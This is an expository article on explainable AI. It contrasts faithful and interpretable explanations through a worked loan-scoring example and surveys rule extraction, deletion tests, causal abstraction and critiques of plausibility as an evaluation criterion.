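# Faithful and Interpretable Explanations of AI Models, and Why Having One Does Not Ensure the Other

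## What it means to explain a model's decision

An explanation of an AI model is an account of what the model did to reach an output, intended for someone such as a patient, a judge, or the engineer who has to repair the model. It should be faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what the model did, and interpretable, meaning that the person can understand and use it. An explanation can have either property without the other.

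### Weights, activations and outputs

Most current AI models are neural networks, which compute their outputs through a long series of arithmetic operations. The input is a list of numbers, which may represent an applicant's income and debts, the brightness of pixels, or words. The first layer multiplies these numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. The result is a new list of numbers, called the layer's activation. The next layer does the same to that list, and so on until the last layer produces the output, which may be a score, a label or the next word of a text. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, while the activations depend on the input.

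Anyone who has a model's weights and input can recompute every step, but the steps don't mean anything to them. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) contrasts networks with decision trees, where each branch tests a named feature and a reader can see which features matter. Many of the nodes and connections in a network don't correspond to any concept used to describe the problem. It is often hard to tell by inspecting a network which features contribute to a prediction, and very hard to tell how they interact.

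An explanation is supposed to close that gap, so it depends on both the model and the reader. Definitions tend to emphasize one or the other. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, defines an explanation as a simple model, visualization or text that approximates a more complex model in terms a person can interpret. Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, focus on the receiver and define explaining as presenting something so that the receiver understands it, learns from it and finds that it meets their expectations. Their definition involves truth only through the word "knowledge", and an account can meet a person's expectations without being true.

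### Four forms of explanation

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. People usually draw the scores for a text or an image as a heat map. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat such a map as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others. Researchers can test that claim by deleting the highest-scoring words and checking whether the model changes its answer.

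A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates the original and that people interpret in its place. In *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) trained 8,922 linear models to imitate a network with more than six million parameters that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries. Each linear model used the words in a summary to predict the network's probability for one code. The training did not use the correct codes, because the goal was to copy the network, including its mistakes. LIME, a well-known method, fits a linear model around a single prediction.

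A circuit is a partial map of the network's own units and connections, unlike a surrogate, which stands in for the network. The circuit shows which units or groups of units respond to something in the input, which later units they feed, and how the result reaches the output.

An explanation can also be written text. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) collected about 570,000 explanations written by people and trained networks to write similar ones for their own predictions. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, if a woman is walking her dog in the park, then a person is in the park, because a woman is a person and walking in the park implies being there. That explanation gives a good reason for the prediction, but Camburu warns that a sound argument in the text does not establish that the network used it. A second model can also write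 the text, taking the first model's activations as its input.

Surrogates like LIME are post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method explains the model after it has been trained. The alternative is to build a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree or a linear formula with a few terms. Such a model is its own explanation, but Wood-Doughty and colleagues note that even a simple model can be hard to interpret when its input features are complicated. Jacovi and Goldberg add that any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" has to be checked. Their example is attention, a component of language networks that assigns weights to the words of the input. Researchers had taken those weights for a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on whether that explanation was faithful.

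### A refused loan

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a network of 40,000 weights, and suppose that all this arithmetic, for every possible applicant, comes to the following:

score = 0.5 + 0.2 × income − 0.3 × debt − 2.0 × postcode flag

The bank approves any application that scores above zero. It measures income and debt on its own scale, and the flag is 1 for addresses in certain districts and 0 elsewhere. An applicant with income 0, debt 1 and flag 1 scores 0.5 − 0.3 − 2.0 = −1.8, so the bank refuses the loan.

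Changing one input at a time shows that the flag drove the refusal. Setting the debt to 0 raises the score to −1.5, and the bank still refuses. Removing the flag and leaving the debt unchanged raises the score to +0.2, and the bank approves.

Real networks rarely boil down to one line. The example is useful because this one does, so there is no doubt about the right answer when the applicant asks for an explanation. Here are four things the bank could send:

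| | The applicant can follow it | The applicant cannot follow it |
|---|---|---|
| True of the network | "Your postcode is flagged" | The list of all 40,000 weights |
| False of the network | "Your debt is too high" | A meaningless heat map of the application form, drawn without reference to the network |

The list of weights is completely accurate, and a programmer could rebuild every score from it, but the applicant would learn nothing. The heat map is useless to everyone, though it might look technical enough to be accepted as an explanation.

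The sentence about debt is the most worrying. It is short, polite and typical of what banks write, and it is partly true, since the debt did take 0.3 off the score. But the debt did not decide the case, so an applicant who believes the letter, pays off the debt and applies again will get a second refusal.

"Your postcode is flagged" is true but incomplete. It leaves out the debt and the fact that an income above 9 would have outweighed the flag. Such omissions are normal. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports a psychological account in which people explain an event by first working out its causes and then selecting a few to pass on. The important point here is that the bank selected a cause whose removal reverses the decision.

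The one-line formula, which is not in the table, belongs in the same cell as the postcode sentence, at least for an applicant who can do a little arithmetic. As an explanation of how an application turns into a score, the formula is exactly as faithful as the weights, because it gives the same score in every case. It also uses four numbers instead of 40,000. The weights are hard to read because they are a bad way of writing down this function, not because they are accurate. It is much harder to determine whether a large network has any comparably short description.

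Wood-Doughty and colleagues describe two ways an explanation method can be faithful or interpretable but not both. It can explain a model accurately in high-dimensional lists of features that no human can interpret, or it can produce concise, plain-language summaries that have nothing to do with the model's calculations.

### Where the distinction comes from

People were arguing about how to explain a program's decisions before neural networks worked well. In the 1970s and 1980s, the programs that needed explaining were expert systems, which apply if-then rules taken from human specialists. MYCIN, an expert system for diagnosing infectious diseases, let its user type WHY or HOW and printed an English version of the rules it was applying. These explanations came directly from its reasoning, but Lacave and Díez report that when the chain of rules was long, it was very difficult to get a coherent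 argument from the chain.

Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, thought such traces suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than the people who used it. They proposed deliberately separating the explanation from the system's reasoning. They argued that an effective explanation often has to reorganise the actual line of reasoning substantially and add knowledge to support the result. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, stated more openly that if the system's strategy is too complicated for the user, the explainer can substitute one the user will understand. Wick defended this by arguing that human experts do the same, since they remember only part of how they solved a problem and reconstruct the rest using sources such as textbook knowledge.

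This design is reasonable if the user wants to know whether a diagnosis is sound, but poor if the user wants to know what the program did, since a well-argued case for the diagnosis may describe reasoning the program never followed. The explanations were not completely separate from the program's reasoning, because Wick and Thompson's prototype, REX, built them around clues from the real reasoning process. Still, Wick and Thompson had knowingly given up the guarantee that an explanation would match what the program did.

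A year earlier, Moore and Paris (1991) had taken the opposite position in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*. Their first requirement is fidelity, which means that an explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning to earn trust. They ruled out text that a programmer writes in advance, because no one can be sure it still matches the program after the program changes. The explainer must instead generate its sentences from the same knowledge that the program uses to solve problems. Naturalness and sensitivity to what the user knows and wants come further down the list. Moore and Paris hoped to satisfy all of these requirements at once, but they listed them separately.

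The same demands returned with neural networks, and this time researchers measured how well they were met. Work on rule extraction aimed to turn a trained network into rules that a person could read. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) provided what became the field's standard way to evaluate such rules, which *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) sets out as four criteria. Fidelity is the share of test cases on which the rules and the network give the same answer. Accuracy is the share of test cases that the rules get right. Consistency is whether rules extracted after different training runs classify the same cases alike. Comprehensibility depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

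In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), Craven and Shavlik reported both the size of the decision trees produced by an algorithm called Trepan and how often the trees agreed with the networks they explained. Trepan generates inputs, records how the network classifies them, and grows a tree from the results, extending it at each step where doing so could most increase its agreement with the network. To keep the trees readable, Craven and Shavlik capped them at 15 internal nodes, each of which is one test. On four problems (heart disease, congressional voting and two involving DNA), the trees averaged between 9 and 12 internal nodes and agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of the test cases.

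These are good results for 1996, but both measures are limited. Craven and Shavlik found comprehensibility "problematic to measure", so they counted nodes and symbols instead of testing readers. The fidelity figure counts matching answers, regardless of how the network reached them. If the flagged applicants at the bank happened to be the only ones in debt, the rule "refuse anyone in debt" could match the network's decisions perfectly and still be wrong about the reason. The meaning of "fidelity" is still unsettled. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) replaces the word with its own terms, on the grounds that earlier work often measured agreement with the training data and not with the network.

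Zhou objected that the standard mixed up two goals. When the network gets a case wrong, rules that copy the mistake gain fidelity and lose accuracy, while rules that correct it do the reverse. Somebody who wants a good, readable classifier should therefore ignore fidelity, and somebody who wants to understand the network should ignore accuracy. Zhou seems clearly right. Rules that leave out the postcode flag might well predict repayment better than the bank's network does, but they would give a wrong account of why the bank refused the loan.

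Herman recast the distinction in 2017 as one between descriptive and persuasive explanations. A descriptive method aims for the highest fidelity that its format allows. A persuasive one gives up some fidelity to suit the user's knowledge and preferences. Even ordinary simplification counts as persuasive in this sense, such as cutting off a 40-level decision tree at level 10 so that people can read it. Herman worried about how researchers choose between methods, because users understand and trust models more readily when the models match their expectations. If researchers score explanations by how users respond, then past some point they will favor explanations that fit users' mistaken expectations over those that fit the model. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) applies the same terms to the text that language models write about their own answers, and notes that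 people often class such text as persuasive.

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. These terms are now usual in research on language models. Both were in use before their paper, but Jacovi and Goldberg objected that most researchers did not say which one they meant. An explanation can be understood without being plausible, though writers often conflate the two. For example, an applicant can understand "your postcode is flagged" and still find it hard to believe.

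Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system whose explanations would be useful but false. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights looked better, and they would make better decisions with the system than without it. Yet every explanation would be false, since the highlighted text played no special part in the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that nobody should test faithfulness by asking people to judge an explanation, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

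## Faithfulness, or being true of the model

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Few researchers would object to this definition, but it is hard to apply because the network does arithmetic and the explanation is about things like debts and postcodes. Comparing them requires a way to translate one into the other, and researchers haven't agreed on one. In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) reviewed more than 110 explanation methods for language models and found that researchers tend to define faithfulness by whichever test they are running, which makes results across the field inconsistent.

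### The assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg sorted the existing tests of faithfulness by the assumptions they rely on. They found three and left the question of whether these hold to later work. Each assumption fails in some fairly ordinary case.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Researchers rely on it when they reject a method for giving different explanations of two models with identical outputs, or when they treat a surrogate's fidelity as a measure of faithfulness. Lyu and colleagues give sorting as a counterexample. Different algorithms turn the same list into the same sorted list by different steps, so it would be odd to demand one explanation for all of them.

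The prediction assumption is that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Researchers rely on this assumption in tests where they alter an image slightly, check that the output stays the same, and count any change in the explanation as a failure. But given two photos of cats that differ only in the length of the fur, a classifier could label one "cat" because of the body shape and the other because of the ears, with equal confidence. A faithful explanation would then change from one photo to the other, and this change would count as a failure in the test.

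The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently of the rest. Heat maps depend on it, because they give each part a single number. It fails for XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Changing the first input from 0 to 1 raises the output if the second is 0 and lowers it if the second is 1, so no single number can describe the first input's effect.

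When an explanation fails one of these tests, then, either the explanation is false or the assumption is.

### Outputs and mechanism, one case and every case

An explanation can be faithful to a model's outputs without being faithful to its mechanism. The one-line loan formula gives the network's exact score for every applicant, but two networks could compute that score in different ways. One might add the debt and the postcode penalty to get a risk figure, then subtract that figure from income. Another might subtract debt from income first, then apply the postcode penalty. The statement "The network combines debt and postcode into a risk figure" is true only of the first network, but comparing scores cannot show which network it describes, because both produce the same ones.

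LIME has this limitation by design. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that its fidelity measure compares only the outputs of the original model and the simpler one near one input. LIME therefore gives the same explanation for any two models that behave alike, whatever happens inside them. Its developers presented this as an advantage, and for the applicant it may well be one. But an engineer who wants to remove the postcode penalty has to know where it is in the network, because disabling a combined risk figure would also make the network ignore debt.

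Researchers can often detect information in a network's activations, but the network may not use it, so an explanation based on those activations is not automatically faithful. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models encoded features such as tense and number even though these were irrelevant to the answer.

Explanations also differ in how many decisions they cover. "The postcode flag caused the refusal" is true of the applicant with income 0 and debt 1. Someone with income 0, debt 3 and no flag scores 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, and the bank refuses that application because of the debt. So the postcode explanation is faithful to one decision but false as an account of the bank's refusals in general. Researchers call an explanation of a single decision local and an explanation of the model's behavior across all inputs global.

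Finally, naming a factor correctly is easier than stating its role correctly. "The decision depended on income, debt and postcode" is true, but it would be equally true of a bank that rewarded debt. "Each unit of debt takes 0.3 off the score" could be wrong in many more ways. A vague explanation can therefore do well on a test by claiming little.

### Deletion tests

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets, turned the test of deleting a heat map's top words into two scores. Let x be the input, r the part of it that the explanation picks out, and m the probability that the model assigns to its original answer. Then:

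comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because the model should lose confidence when the important part is removed. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because the model should keep nearly all its confidence when given only the important part.

Suppose the loan network's score gives a refusal probability of 1 / (1 + e^score), which is 0.5 at a score of zero and rises as the score falls. Deleting an item means setting it to 0. The refused applicant with debt 1 and a flagged postcode has a score of −1.8, so the refusal probability is 0.86. Deleting the flag raises the score to +0.2 and lowers the probability to 0.45. Keeping only the flag gives a score of −1.5 and a probability of 0.82.

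| Explanation of the refusal | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| "Your postcode is flagged" | 0.86 − 0.45 = 0.41 | 0.86 − 0.82 = 0.04 |
| "Your debt is too high" | 0.86 − 0.82 = 0.04 | 0.86 − 0.45 = 0.41 |

Both scores favor the postcode explanation, as they should. (The rows mirror each other only because this applicant has just two items that aren't zero, so deleting one is the same as keeping the other.)

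The scores are less helpful when either of two reasons would be enough for a decision. If this applicant's debt is raised to 10, the model's score falls to −4.5, a refusal probability of 0.99. Deleting the flag lowers that probability to 0.92 and deleting the debt lowers it to 0.82, so the bank refuses either way. Comprehensiveness is then 0.06 for the flag and 0.17 for the debt. Someone testing them one at a time might conclude that neither mattered much, even though deleting both gets the loan approved.

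To test a whole heat map, DeYoung and colleagues deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaged the results. On movie reviews, LIME's rankings reached a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention weights and 0.058 for random rankings. Attention weights were therefore worse than LIME at finding the words that the model's answer depended on, even though they better matched the words that human annotators had marked.

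LIME had an advantage in this test, though, because it builds its explanation by altering the input many times and recording the model's predictions, which is close to what the test does. Lyu and colleagues object more generally that a deletion test treats one explanation method, deletion, as the truth by which to judge all the others.

The more common objection is that a review with a fifth of its words missing is often ungrammatical, and the model was probably not trained on anything like it. The model's confidence may drop because the input is strange, and the test would count that drop as evidence that the deleted words mattered. The loan example avoids this problem only because an application with no debt or no flag is normal.

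One remedy is to delete the supposedly important features from the training data too, retrain the model, and see how much worse it gets. When researchers did this with image classifiers, the retrained models were still fairly accurate with 90% of the input removed. This suggests that much of the drop in earlier tests came from how strange the altered images looked to the original models. But as Lyu and colleagues note, the retrained model is a different model from the one that needed explaining. If the bank retrained its network without the postcode flag, the new network might use some other stand-in for the applicant's district, and the bank would learn little from its accuracy about how the old network used the flag.

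Researchers can also test an explanation method by building a dataset for which they know the right explanation. They take a set of reviews, reassign the labels at random, and then change every article to "the" in the reviews now labeled positive and to "a" in the others. Any model that beats chance on this data must be using the articles, so an explanation that highlights "wonderful" is wrong. A method that fails this test is probably unfaithful, but passing is only weak evidence that a method is faithful on real tasks, because the test is so artificial. The same is true of a check in which researchers randomize a model's weights and see whether its heat maps change.

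### Changing the inside of the network

Deletion changes only the input, so it can't distinguish the bank network that computes a risk figure from the one that doesn't. To distinguish them, a researcher has to change something inside the network and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

Geiger and colleagues give this idea a precise form called causal abstraction. It involves a network, a simple algorithm that supposedly explains it, and a translation that turns the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention the translation covers,

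translate(result of the network after the intervention) = result of the algorithm after the translated intervention

The algorithm is an exact account of the network only if changing the network and then translating always gives the same result as translating the change and then making it in the algorithm.

Their worked example is a task with four shapes in two pairs. The right answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False otherwise. The obvious algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, checks whether the second pair matches, and then checks whether those two results are equal. To find out whether a network does the same, a researcher swaps part of one run into another:

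1. Run the algorithm on triangle, triangle, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the output is False.
2. Run it on square, triangle, triangle, triangle, where the first pair doesn't match.
3. Go back to the first run and replace its "first pair matches" with the value from the other run. Now neither pair matches, so the algorithm outputs True.
4. Make the same swap in the network. Copy the activations that supposedly hold "first pair matches" from one run to the other, let the network finish, and see whether it also outputs True.

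This is an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that four neurons held the answer for each pair. With three shapes, there are 81 possible inputs and 531,441 ways to swap both intermediate answers at once, and their code confirmed that the network and the algorithm always agree.

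This is much stronger evidence than matching outputs. A network that solved the task another way would still answer every ordinary input correctly, but after a swap there would be no obvious reason for it to give the specific wrong answers the explanation predicts.

Trained networks are harder because nobody knows in advance which activations represent which variables, and one variable may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore also train the translation between activations and variables. The usual method, distributed alignment search, looks for a rotation of the activations that makes separate groups of numbers correspond to separate variables. *Causal Abstraction* reports that this works for a network trained on the shapes task, even though inspecting the network's weights gives no hint of the algorithm. Training makes the method practical, but the trained translation can itself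 contribute to the result.

### Many accounts of the same network

A perfect score doesn't rule out other explanations that would score just as well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to list all the candidate explanations. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in many ways, such as "at least one, and not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and they counted 56 using formulas of limited depth.

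They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical step consistent with its activations, and found an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where interchange interventions gave perfect agreement. Both algorithms fit, with 159 such placements in total. Most of these accounts contradict each other about which steps the network performs or where it performs them.

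The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of accounts, up to about four functions, but did not solve the problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

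The circuit counts are less alarming than they look, because running a circuit by itself tests only whether it is sufficient to produce the behavior. In the full network, where all the parts run at once, that circuit may contribute little. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria under which an explanation must also justify what it leaves out. But this doesn't help with the 159 placements, which had already passed the swapping test. Preferring the simplest account doesn't help much either, since in these experiments choosing by simplicity did not leave just one.

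Another response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities and make identical predictions, and they use whichever is convenient. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar exchange about distributed alignment search. Critics argued that its interventions can activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism, and defenders replied that the resulting explanations still let people predict and control the network. That reply is a good defense of the explanations' usefulness, but it does little to show that the network computes "at least one" and then "not both", as the explanation was meant to establish.

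Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks may differ from large language models, which train on far more varied data. Their multi-function result gives some reason to hope that the problem disappears at scale, but they are right that anyone who expects this needs to show why.

### When the translation does the work

The other difficulty is more basic. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the translation may be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it, given a few conditions. Mainly, every layer must preserve all the information about the input, and for any output, each layer must have a setting that produces it. The possible inputs must also be countable, as texts are, and the network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

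Roughly, if a layer preserves everything about the input, an elaborate enough translation can compute the algorithm's answer for each swap and then select activations that make the network give that answer. The swap succeeds because the translation contains the algorithm, even though the network does not.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. They used sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. Their candidate algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the recipient accordingly. With a complex non-linear translation, it reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights. Untrained models can't do the task, so that score can't be evidence of how they do it. On the task of comparing two pairs, the candidate algorithm matched the network's third layer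 much less well than earlier layers when the translation was an ordinary rotation. That difference, which seemed to show where the network keeps its intermediate answers, vanished with the complex translation.

The natural reply is to allow only simple translations, such as rotations. In the same experiments, rotations reached near-perfect agreement only for the fully trained model, and their scores roughly tracked how well the model performed the task. But this restriction makes sense only if networks store their variables in a similarly simple way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case where a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly, but small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use clearly non-linear codes. A researcher who allows only rotations would miss variables stored this way.

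Linear translations can also be unfaithful. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some can link causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. On harder tasks, pure rotations failed to find meaningful representations. More flexible linear maps could find them, but were also more likely to find false pathways.

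A more promising check is whether the translation works on new kinds of cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained it on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, as one would expect if it had memorized how to handle particular names. Ordinary test data had not revealed this problem because it used familiar names in new sentences. It also seems sensible to repeat every such analysis on an untrained copy of the network. If the algorithm fits that copy just as well, its score on the trained network is not evidence that the trained network uses it.

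### Why faithfulness comes in degrees

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question is unproductive because the answer will nearly always be no. An explanation approximates the model and loses information, so it will differ from the model on some input. The loan formula is a rare exception. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking instead whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a certain model and task, or for a certain range of inputs.

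Causal abstraction also has a graded version, in which Geiger and colleagues replace exact agreement with a number. That number depends on which interventions the researcher tries, how they measure agreement, and how they summarize the results. An accuracy of 95% therefore means little unless the reader knows which interventions the researcher tried.

A single score for a whole explanation also doesn't show which parts of it are true, and different claims need different evidence. We can test a claim about what would have reversed the decision by changing the application alone. Testing a claim about an intermediate risk figure requires interventions inside the network, and the claim remains doubtful if other explanations pass the same tests. Points on which all the passing explanations agree are better supported than the details on which they differ.

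Suppose the bank's letter reads, "Your postcode flag decided your case. Your debt also lowered your score. We refuse everyone in flagged districts." The first two sentences are true of the applicant with debt 1 and a flagged postcode. The third is false, because someone with a flagged postcode, no debt and an income of 10 scores +0.5 and gets the loan. Rating the letter two-thirds faithful would not help a neighbor in that position who reads it and decides not to apply.

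## Interpretability, or being understood by a reader

The interpretability of an explanation is how well a given reader can understand it and use it for a given task in the time available. The one-line loan formula suits an applicant who can multiply and has ten minutes, but not one who is on the phone to the bank and has to decide immediately whether to ask for a review. An engineer who has to find the postcode penalty inside the network will understand the formula at once but can't use it for that task.

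*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) quotes a definition that is an extreme version of this idea. Under that definition, a text or diagram is an explanation only in relation to what the learner already knows, the situation, and what the learner is trying to do.

How interpretable a model is depends only partly on the reader, though. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes transparency at three levels. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model and work out its output by hand. It is decomposable if each part makes sense separately, as a rule that takes 0.3 off the score for each unit of debt does. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the procedure that trained it. How simple a model must be to count as simulatable depends on the person, but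 *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) repeats Lipton's point that human capacity is limited, so people would stop disagreeing once the model grew by a few orders of magnitude. They might disagree about whether a formula with twenty terms is simulatable, but not about a model with 40,000 weights, which nobody can hold in their head.

### Legible, understood, predictive, convincing

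Writers on the subject often use "interpretable" for four different things: legibility, comprehension, simulatability, and plausibility. "Your application fell outside our multivariate tolerance band" is legible because it is a well-formed English sentence, but most applicants would have no idea what it meant. They would comprehend it if they could put it in their own words. Simulatability, in the sense that matters for explanations, is whether a reader can use the explanation to predict what the model will do in new or altered cases. This is less demanding than Lipton's version because the reader doesn't have to calculate anything. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems.

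The bank's false letter, "Your debt is too high", is easy to understand and convincing, but it leads the applicant to a wrong prediction. The true explanation, "Your postcode is flagged", is harder to believe, but anyone who relies on it will correctly predict that the same application from an unflagged address would succeed.

Prediction is the most informative of these tests, but readers may fail it either because the explanation is false or because they couldn't follow a true one. Researchers have used it to measure both faithfulness and interpretability. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss a proposal to measure faithfulness by having people reproduce a model's decision from the input and the explanation alone, which works only if those people understand the explanation. Some readers would predict correctly even without the explanation, so the test needs a comparison group that doesn't see it.

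Legibility and usefulness can move in opposite directions. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured both for natural language autoencoders (NLAs). In an NLA, one model turns an activation into text and another rebuilds the activation from that text. To measure usefulness, a separate language model answered questions using only the text. To measure legibility, another counted writing faults such as repetition and unfinished sentences. As training went on, the texts became more useful but had more writing faults.

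### Who takes the test

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations into three levels by how close they come to real use.

Application-grounded evaluation, which has real experts perform the real task, provides the best evidence but is the most expensive. For a diagnostic system, *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) suggests having doctors make diagnoses with the system's help and comparing their performance with a reasonable baseline.

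In human-grounded evaluation, people perform a simplified task. *Explain To Decide* (2023) lists three such tasks. In a forced choice, people pick the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they work out how a change to the input would alter the output. Only the forced choice records which explanation people prefer, so it could easily favor the letter about debt.

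Functionally grounded evaluation uses a countable proxy instead of people, as Craven and Shavlik did when they counted the nodes in their trees. This is reasonable when a method is still in development or an experiment on people would be unethical, but someone eventually has to check that smaller trees help readers. Tests on people are not standardized. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) points out that no specific protocol exists for measuring simulatability. Its survey used multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, while earlier work compared people's estimates with the true output of a linear model.

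### The case against plausibility

Plausibility is popular because it is easy to measure. Researchers ask people to mark the words or parts of an image that justify the right answer, then score an explanation by its overlap with those marks. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced new explanation methods. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, making it the most common of the review's twelve criteria.

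The people marking the words have never seen inside the model, so their marks show what they would have based the decision on themselves. Suppose the bank asked its loan officers to mark whatever on the application form justified a refusal. They would probably mark the debt. "Your debt is too high" would then get a full score and "your postcode is flagged" would get zero, even though the model refused the loan because of the postcode. The score is least reliable when the model relies on a reason that no decent loan officer would give, which is also when an explanation is most needed.

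A convincing explanation may do little damage when the decision is correct, but when the decision is wrong, it removes the reader's best chance of noticing. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case.

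*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* argues that choosing methods for their plausibility makes such cases more common and prevents people and models from doing better together than either does alone. To do better than the model, people have to know when to overrule it, and explanations that are equally convincing for right and wrong answers don't help them decide.

In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg object to making plausibility a goal. People explain things for many reasons, including to persuade, but persuasion is the explainer's goal. The person asking wants to understand the decision and may not want to be persuaded that it was right. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore regard pursuing plausibility as an ethical problem. When the model is wrong, a plausible but false explanation makes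 an innocent mistake more like a lie.

Plausibility still has some value. According to the 2023 critique, plausible explanations are easier to understand, though they are not the only ones people can understand. Plausibility also becomes useful once there is good evidence that an explanation is faithful. Rizzo and colleagues mention an image classifier that recognized huskies by the snow around them. If a heat map faithfully shows the classifier's reliance on snow, its implausibility is its most useful feature, because it helps the reader notice a defect in the classifier.

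The critique would keep plausibility as a way to help users decide when to trust a model. Developers could train explanations to look convincing mainly when the model is right. This is a sensible aim for a decision aid. However, Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system of random highlights would achieve it without being faithful at all. Readers should be free to judge a model's reasons by their plausibility, but a method scored on plausibility leaves them without the evidence they need to do so.

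### True and misunderstood

Readers can also misinterpret an explanation that is faithful and easy to read. Jacovi and Goldberg's second paper examines text classifiers made of two parts. A selector reads the whole text and picks out some words, and a predictor sees only those words and gives the answer. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably had no other input.

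Suppose such a classifier wrongly labels this invented review as negative: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose also that "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review in its training data than "disappointed", which also appears in phrases like "not disappointed". The selector arrives at "negative" because of "Iran", and changing that word to "Hawaii" would flip the classifier's answer to positive.

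But the developers also trained the selector to pick the words that people pick, and people avoid justifying a verdict by naming a country. So the selector sends "disappointed" to the predictor. During training, the predictor received that word only when the selector had already chosen "negative", so it outputs "negative" too.

The predictor did receive only the word "disappointed", but the reader will conclude that the classifier gave too much weight to a mild complaint, and will have no reason to suspect that it is biased against Iran. The reader adds what Jacovi and Goldberg call social attribution, the human habit of explaining behavior by intentions. The reader assumes that the selector gathers the evidence and the predictor then weighs it, as two people might divide the work, but the training does not guarantee that division.

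The example is fictional, but Jacovi and Goldberg looked for signs of the same thing in real systems. They trained another network to guess a classifier's answer from only the positions of the selected words. On movie reviews with two possible answers, it guessed right 54% of the time for one system and 69% for another, compared with 50% by chance. The positions carried some information about the answer, but Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictors used it. Reviewers may just tend to put praise and complaints in different places.

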